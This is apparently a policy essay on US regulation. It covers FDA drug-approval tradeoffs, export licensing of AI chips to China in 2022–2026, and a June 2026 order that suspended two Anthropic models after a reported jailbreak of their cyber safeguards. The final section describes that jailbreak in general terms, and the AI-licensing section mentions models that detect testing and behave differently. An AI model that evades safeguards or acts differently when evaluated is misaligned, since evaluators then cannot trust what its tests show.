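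In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published the same year, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals had begun to bunch up just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting the FDA's most serious warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 study.

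The two results are compatible. Philipson and colleagues compared a faster system with a slower one, while Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs within the faster system. Shorter reviews may have saved many lives overall even if reviewers made worse decisions in the last few weeks before a deadline. The upper limit from Philipson and colleagues also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. If haste made those decisions worse, the FDA could keep most of the benefit of deadlines by making it easier to extend a review when staff still have doubts. The deadlines suited the industry, but AIDS patients had also campaigned against delay, so it would be hard to call the deadlines capture.

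### How strong the proof should be

The FDA can also trade wrongful refusals against wrongful approvals by changing the standard of proof. It usually expects a trial in which an ineffective drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the chance that would minimize total expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the result was 23.9 to 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much milder, it was 1.2 to 1.5%, so the standard test is slightly too lax for those drugs.

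An earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives the figures behind the calculation. It assumes that half the drugs in trials work. The expected harm is then

½ × c₁ × (αN + n) + ½ × c₂ × N × (β + γn),

where N is the number of patients with the disease and n is the number in each of the trial's two groups. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of refusing a good one is β. The side effects of a useless drug cost each patient c₁, and going without a good drug costs each patient c₂, on a scale where death counts as 1. Larger trials take longer, so γ, set at 0.00004, stands for the share of a good drug's benefit that patients lose for each extra person per group.

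Montazerhodjat and Lo used disease statistics to set c₁, the harm of taking a useless drug, at 0.07 for every drug. They set c₂, the harm of going without a good drug, at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. By these values, going without a good drug is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one for a patient with pancreatic cancer, but only about 70% as bad for a patient with prostate cancer.

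About 22,700 Americans in the data had pancreatic cancer. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, a 27.9% chance of passing a useless drug and a 1.2% chance of rejecting a good one. Under the formula, its expected harm is equivalent to about 690 deaths. A conventional trial, with 1,345 patients per group, a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug and a 10% chance of rejecting a good one, has an expected harm equivalent to about 1,300 deaths. Enlarging the conventional trial to about 2,100 patients per group would reduce that to about 920. Much of the extra harm therefore comes from trials that are too small to detect good drugs reliably, and the rest comes from the 2.5% limit.

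In the 2015 paper, the optimal risk of approving an ineffective drug was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. These results support the claim that approval is too strict for many deadly diseases, but they don't support loosening it across the board.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of candidate drugs work. If they do, 22% of the drugs approved under the looser test for pancreatic cancer would be useless, compared with about 3% under the conventional test. If only one candidate in ten worked, the looser test's figure would rise to 72%, and the best test would be stricter. The formula also leaves out the price of useless drugs and the chance that companies would submit weaker candidates once the test became easier.

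FDA staff can already accept weaker evidence for a drug that treats a deadly disease, but they don't calculate a threshold in this way. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to harm from drugs it approves compared with harm from keeping useful drugs off the market, partly because it wants to avoid blame. The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes the draft because the first approach it offers for designing such trials still limits the rate of false positives.

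The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and sometimes moves a type of device into a class with lighter requirements. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared these types with similar ones that weren't moved. After the change, companies invented more and better devices, and more firms entered the market, especially small and inexperienced ones. Serious injuries and deaths didn't measurably rise, and in some cases they fell. Rogers thinks this is because devices with full FDA approval have some protection from lawsuits, so makers of less regulated devices had more reason to worry about being sued. But the FDA presumably chose devices it already understood well, so the finding may not hold for the riskiest or newest ones.

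Speed can matter even more in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for both health and the wider economy.

### OxyContin and aducanumab

The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller from Purdue Pharma, in December 1995. According to its label, slow release "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". No trial had tested this, and crushing the tablet defeated the slow release. Purdue's sales staff used the claim to reassure doctors until the FDA took it off the label in 2001. Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who oversaw the review, went to work for Purdue in 1998. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about how addictive the drug was.

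OxyContin did great harm. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022), Abby Alpert and colleagues studied states that required doctors to fill in special forms to prescribe opioids like OxyContin. Purdue marketed OxyContin less in those states, and overdose deaths there grew much more slowly for two decades after the drug's launch.

This looks more like capture than most of the cases so far. The 1962 law required evidence for a drug's claims, the FDA let an untested claim through, and the company profited. Wright's new job makes people suspect a deal, but nobody has proved one, and reviewers may have found the theory plausible. A single label is also not the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss look for. The case is equally useful as a warning about labels, since a drug can deserve approval for severe pain while one careless sentence on its label encourages doctors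 to prescribe it for much else.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, its drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly than those on the placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers rejected the case for the drug almost unanimously. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that it removed the protein amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

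Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated the approval and published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* in December 2022. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year starting in July 2019, and found that the FDA hadn't kept proper records of all of them. FDA staff had also worked with Biogen on a joint briefing document for the advisers, so the advisers didn't get a fully independent account of the evidence.

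Regulators and companies have good reasons to talk, and the FDA was also under pressure from patients' groups, which wanted a treatment for a disease that had few. Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation supports a somewhat looser test for Alzheimer's drugs, with a 5% chance of passing a useless one. But it assumes that everyone follows a rule fixed before the trial. Looking afterwards for a benefit in the better of two conflicting trials can make the real chance of error much higher. The committees' evidence points to something like Kwak's cultural capture, in which officials come to see a problem as the company does, but it doesn't show that Biogen bought the decision.

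Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited the damage by deciding in 2022 to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Few people took the drug, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling it.

### The FDA in 2026

Recent complaints about the FDA concern political favouritism more than industry influence. In June 2025 the agency announced a voucher scheme to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities, including affordability and production in the United States. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual. Critics suspected that the scheme favoured companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands, such as lower prices.

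The vouchers decided whose drug got reviewed first, without changing the legal standard for approval. Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), an opinion piece co-written by a former FDA medical reviewer, accuses the administration of tying some approvals to political considerations. If this is right, the scheme put political leaders' wishes ahead of the FDA's scientific judgment. That wouldn't be capture by the industry, though the favoured companies gained from it, and lower prices benefit the public. The former head of the FDA's new-drugs office objected to the scheme's timetable, calling it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS's *DIA*). Even industry groups asked for more openness about the scheme (RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*).

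Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the scheme, but the health department denies this. McGovern notes that the FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May. According to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, the agency also seems to have paused publishing its refusal letters. Outsiders need those letters to judge whether a refusal was wrongful, because without them a company can describe the FDA's reasons as it likes.

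The FDA is short of leaders and staff as well. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November, and the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting head on November 30 (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The agency has more than 1,000 open jobs after the layoffs and departures of 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Short-staffed reviewers can miss a danger or delay a good drug.

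### Licensing AI models like drugs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate committee in May 2023 an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Several academics and advocacy groups have named the FDA as an example to follow. In 2026 the United States reviewed some AI models before their release, but it has no licensing system on the scale of drug approval.

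Parts of the FDA's method would transfer well to AI. Developers rather than the public could carry the burden of proof, and a regulator could analyse their raw test data instead of accepting a summary. A developer could release a model first to a few users and then to more, much as drug trials grow from dozens of people to thousands. The regulator could also require developers to report serious incidents after release. The history since 1962 also suggests giving the regulator a deadline for decisions from the start, with extra time for hard cases, and having it publish its reasons for refusals.

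Knowing what to test is harder for AI than for drugs. A cancer trial can count how many patients are alive after two years, and everyone agrees that survival matters. AI researchers have no comparable endpoint. A general-purpose model might help one person write software and another attack a computer network, and no single measure covers both. In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) are wary of copying drug approval because it's hard to say what the product is when several companies may contribute to the finished system, and because nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms.

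AI models are cheaper to test than drugs. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, the true rate is probably below about one in 1,000. A developer can run a million test questions, and if none produces a dangerous answer, the rate is probably below about three in a million. But that estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use. Doctors can learn a lot about future patients from a random sample, whereas people who want to misuse a model will look for the questions that testers missed. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

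Models also change after release. A tablet keeps the same ingredients for decades, while a developer may update a model every few weeks, and customers can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Requiring a new approval for each change would be very slow, but if regulators approved only the first version, people would soon be using versions that no regulator had reviewed. The FDA faces the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. Since 2022 the law has let a manufacturer submit a plan of expected changes with its application and, once the FDA approves the plan, make those changes without applying again. This works when the manufacturer can predict the changes and their effects, which is easier for software that reads X-rays than for a frontier model.

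A review of 10 to 12 months, like those for drugs, would use up much of the useful life of many AI models, whereas a good drug can be valuable for decades. For most models, experience with medical devices suggests light requirements and liability for harm. The case for approval before release is strongest for the few models that could do great and irreversible damage, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights.

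## Export licences for AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, weighs the risks when a company asks to sell a product, much as the FDA does. The FDA announces the drugs it approves, but export licences are confidential by law unless the government decides that publishing them is in the national interest. Until November 2026, outsiders therefore knew little about which Chinese companies had permission to buy American AI chips.

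### How a licence works

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will use it. BIS measures power mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about

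1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The seller applies to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. If the departments disagree, a Commerce official decides, but the other departments can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, then to cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. Officials have 90 days to settle an application or send it to the president.

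An applicant's chance of getting a licence depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will almost certainly reject the application, while under case-by-case review, officials judge each sale on its facts. BIS can switch between them overnight because export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public first.

### Four years of changing rules

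BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022 to keep the Chinese military and intelligence services from using them for weapons design and surveillance. The restriction covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later BIS restricted those versions too, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20.

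In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to the whole world. BIS argued that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Eighteen close allies kept nearly free access. Most other countries, including Poland, India and Switzerland, got a cap of about 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027, though approved companies could import more. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The caps never applied, although BIS didn't formally remove the rule until November 2026.

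US policy on chip exports to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 there. In July it promised to grant those licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

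A rule in the Federal Register (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 from presumed denial to case-by-case review if their memory bandwidth was also below a set limit. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, and the rule lists it and the H200 as examples, so BIS evidently set the limits to fit products it had already decided to allow. The seller must certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

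The testing has to take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan enter the country before they go to China. The government can then collect its 25% as an import duty rather than as an export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

The interim rule of November 2026 tightened policy again by restricting chips for data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

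### What the licensing records contain

Congress can see export licence files even when the public can't. The 2018 export control law requires the Commerce Department to provide them if the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee asks. The Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks pointed this out when Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded information about the planned chip sales. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of the China licences.

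According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved just over 879,000, or about 26%. BIS may have refused the rest or not yet decided. The approvals, issued from December 2025 to May 2026, still covered more than 17 times as many chips as the diffusion rule's basic cap would have allowed Poland, a NATO ally, over three years. Under the 50% limit, Nvidia and AMD could send all of the approved chips to China only if they shipped at least 1.76 million of the same chips to American customers.

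Hardly any of the chips had been shipped by then. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. The records are therefore good evidence of how BIS made decisions, but any harm the approvals could cause has mostly not happened.

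Four of the approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for about 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this made him doubt whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But Tencent, which got more than half of the 272,000 chips, had already been on the list since January 2025.

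The checks on less famous buyers look worse. On 7 November The New York Times reported that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or build them into servers. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). New Matrix, one of the approved server builders, was about 17 months old. Reporters who went to its registered address outside Beijing found an empty building, and the property managers had never heard of the company. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the investigation, adds that New Matrix's owners were linked to an investment fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund, but nobody has confirmed this.

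### Nvidia's influence

Huang had lobbied for months to sell the H200 in China. He also advised the White House on AI and was a big donor to its new ballroom, according to *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026). Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025, up from about $1 million a year earlier. The White House says that outside managers run his portfolio by copying stock indexes and that he can't influence what they buy. Even if that is true, he gains when Nvidia's share price rises.

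There is some evidence that this influence reached the licensing staff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Haste would help explain how a company with an empty office passed review, though a fast review can still be careful.

The revenue share gave the government a financial reason to approve sales. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the approved chips would sell for about $22 billion and bring the government $5.5 billion. The government receives this money only if it approves the sales, whereas the FDA collects user fees whether or not it approves the product.

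In November, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back and reportedly dialled into a board meeting to argue for it (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). The board reinstated him on 23 November, while a federal investigation was still under way. Nvidia said that input from senior levels of government had satisfied the directors that he posed no security risk.

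This episode can't explain the H200 approvals, which came months earlier, and in this case the government pressured the company. Trump's stated reasons were that Nvidia's fall had dragged down the stock market and that a Chinese company might hire Huang. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was among the officials who helped persuade the board, and his department decides on Nvidia's licences. An official who has just fought to restore a company's chief executive will find it awkward to refuse that company a licence, or to punish it if an investigation goes badly. Lawmakers are already asking whether officials mishandled an earlier inquiry into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

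By Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the industry's efforts are well documented, but its results are less consistent. Nvidia got what it wanted in May, July and December 2025, but it lost in April 2025, when the government restricted the H20 in the same week that NPR reported that a dinner with Trump had saved the chip. It lost again in November 2026, within days of Huang's resignation. In Peltzman's terms, siding with the company had suddenly become more politically damaging.

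Trump announced the H200 sales himself, and BIS wrote the rule afterwards. If there was capture, it was mostly in the White House, and rules that protect BIS staff from industry wouldn't have prevented it. The clearest failure inside BIS is its vetting of buyers. The January rule relies on buyers to keep unauthorised users away from the chips, and BIS can hardly judge whether a buyer will do that if nobody can find the buyer's office. Whether or not selling H200s to China was wise, this vetting falls short of the administration's own policy. But rushed or overstretched officials could have made the same mistake without wanting to help Nvidia.

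### Trade bargaining and dependence on American chips

The administration had reasons for selling chips to China that didn't depend on Nvidia's interests, including trade. In the autumn of 2025 the United States and China agreed a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended a rule that would have extended the restrictions on a blacklisted company to any business in which it held at least a half share. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) keeps that rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Nvidia's lobbying doesn't explain this concession, which covers every industry, though the concession may have made it easier for companies with blacklisted owners to get chips.

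David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the bargaining argument openly when he endorsed a post saying that a bill to control chip sales would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The argument is that a president who can offer or withhold chips has something to trade. This fits the frequent reversals better than capture does, since a company would prefer permission it could count on. But it is hard to test, because almost any sale or refusal could be part of a bargain.

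The other argument is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it costly to switch to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. Nvidia's sales also deprive Huawei of revenue it could spend on developing a better chip. In July 2025, Lutnick defended sales of the H20, which he described as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, by saying he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". By December the administration was applying the same reasoning to the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing speed.

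The policy can create dependence only if American chips replace Chinese ones. If Chinese companies want more chips than anyone can supply, they'll buy both Nvidia's and Huawei's, and the sales will add to China's total. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, so a shortage was likely. Beijing has also made the policy less likely to succeed by discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, presumably because it fears the dependence that Lutnick saw as an opportunity.

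Many in Congress were unconvinced. At a House hearing in January 2026, witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that more American chips could greatly help China (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026). A week later the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for Mast's bill to require licences for certain chips, despite the White House's opposition (Roll Call, 2026). Such a lopsided vote in a committee led by the president's own party is decent evidence that elected officials thought the sales were against the public interest, though it isn't conclusive, because the committee's members deal with security more than with trade.

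### Delays, caps and lost sales

H200 applications reportedly moved fast, but other exporters had faced long delays. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications for goods of all kinds were waiting at BIS, and an official called it the longest backlog in more than thirty years. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS had taken 38 days on average and refused only about 2% of applications. Such delays are a clear form of over-restriction, because most of the exports would have been approved anyway. They also make political connections more valuable, because a company with access to the president can avoid the wait.

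The caps on friendly countries are harder to judge. BIS accepted in the diffusion rule that foreign users would find valuable applications that American companies would miss. It also tried to spare small buyers by exempting 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Few university laboratories would have needed more. The caps would mainly have affected large data centres, where both the benefit and the risk of diversion were greatest. A limit per country is a crude way to deal with that risk, because an honest Polish cloud company would have lost its chance to buy once other Polish companies had used up the allowance.

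According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States from the licence requirement in the five countries it newly covers, which include Malaysia, as long as the exporter reports the sale. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption has a security rationale, because American companies are easier to investigate and punish, but it also protects the largest cloud companies from local entrants. Exempting any operator that passed the same security audit would protect them less.

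Data centres that already rent a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Officials normally have up to 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

Nvidia's lost sales in China are large, but they overstate the loss to society. China accounted for about $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer use. Much of that was real waste, because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and few others wanted it. Blocking sales of a chip that other customers want wastes much less, because the factory can supply them instead. Nvidia's total revenue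 grew by more than half over the following year.

There is little good evidence about the effect on researchers. A Chinese hospital that wants fifty H200s to study medical scans has to meet the same conditions as Tencent, and the laboratory tests and security procedures cost far more per chip on a small order. Renting chips is easier. The November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s applies to all the Chinese customers of a data centre, or of a linked group of data centres, combined, and leaves room for most academic projects. But a data centre close to that limit has a strong incentive to turn away small Chinese customers rather than risk needing a licence.

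### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

If the controls had no effect on China's progress, all the burdens they imposed would be over-restriction. In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees said after a classified briefing that controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened America's lead, although smuggling and remote access were undermining them (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Their statement is weak evidence of the controls' effect, because both men favour strict controls and the evidence they heard is secret.

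Both supporters and critics of the controls cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had made with slower connections to get around the 2022 rule. Its engineers wrote special code to work around the slow connections, and it reported a cost of under $6 million for the final training run. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, only four months after o1 was first shown to the public. Critics of the controls concluded that Chinese engineers had learned to be efficient because chips were scarce.

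DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The H800 was also legal to buy until October 2023, so R1 is better evidence of the gap in the first rule than of the effect of the rules that followed. A more efficient developer also gains more from each extra chip. The controls didn't stop China from building good models, and few people had expected them to, but DeepSeek's success can't show how much further Chinese developers would have got with as many chips as they wanted.

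The chip controls have probably encouraged Chinese substitutes too. Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have a strong reason to buy from Huawei, even if its chips are worse. China had been paying to build up its own chip industry since 2014, though, so some of the growth would have happened regardless. The main obstacle now is manufacturing. ASML has never been able to ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and without them Chinese factories struggle to make good chips in large numbers. As long as the controls on these machines hold, they limit the supply of substitutes and make the chip controls much less likely to backfire.

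The controls probably limited how much computing power Chinese developers had. Nobody has reliably established how many months the controls gained or whether those months were worth the cost.

### Identifying cloud customers

Chip controls do little good if a Chinese company can rent the same chips under another name. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The idea goes back to an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

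Banks already have to identify their customers, so the method and its limits are familiar. A cloud company can cheaply check a passport or registration certificate, but New Matrix presumably had a certificate too. Finding out who owns the customer and who will actually use the chips is harder. A small cloud company that can't afford to investigate may refuse all foreign start-ups. Limiting the deeper checks to customers who rent hundreds of chips would exempt nearly everyone, although a determined buyer could split its order among several companies.

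The November rule indirectly requires some of these checks. Because it depends on what the seller knows, careful sellers will ask data centres where their customers are headquartered. But a seller who asks fewer questions may win more business, so a universal duty to identify customers would treat competitors more equally.

### Congress in December 2026

The scandal gave supporters of stricter controls a new chance to pass them through the annual defence bill. Congress passes this bill almost every year, so it attracts proposals that would fail alone. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan effort to add chip controls to it. One proposed addition was the Chip Security Act, which is meant to reveal where exported chips end up. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced that act. In early December Congress was still negotiating, and none of these additions was law.

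Huang gave a closed-door interview to members of two House committees on 1 December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate Nvidia and the chip sales. The chairs will be able to demand the licence files without the administration's consent, including those from after May 2026, which Mast's release didn't cover.

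## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended its use of export law from chips to AI models. It ordered the developer Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic had shut both down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

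### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending their own systems.

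That week, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune investigation (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), reports that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm both models were offline.

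Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners" in the United States use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The Commerce Department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

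Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. Just Security notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter required a licence before any "foreign person" could have access to either model. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to a Canadian visiting Chicago, or to many of its own staff.

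Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many never log in to Anthropic, because their employers have built its models into sales tools or programming software, and Anthropic sees only the request. Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, and any wrong guess about a user could have led to them. Turning the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply at once.

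The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client note, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied worldwide. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under both provisions, it is unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives answers but never the model's weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export. The pending Remote Access Security Act would also be unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote use.

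In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) still found the government's authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another argument, that foreign developers could copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. It finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

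### How dangerous the bypass was

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration.

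Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over who was using an earlier version of Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, so officials had some reason to worry about a weakness in those safeguards.

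Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so nearly all new releases would stop if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak.

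More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

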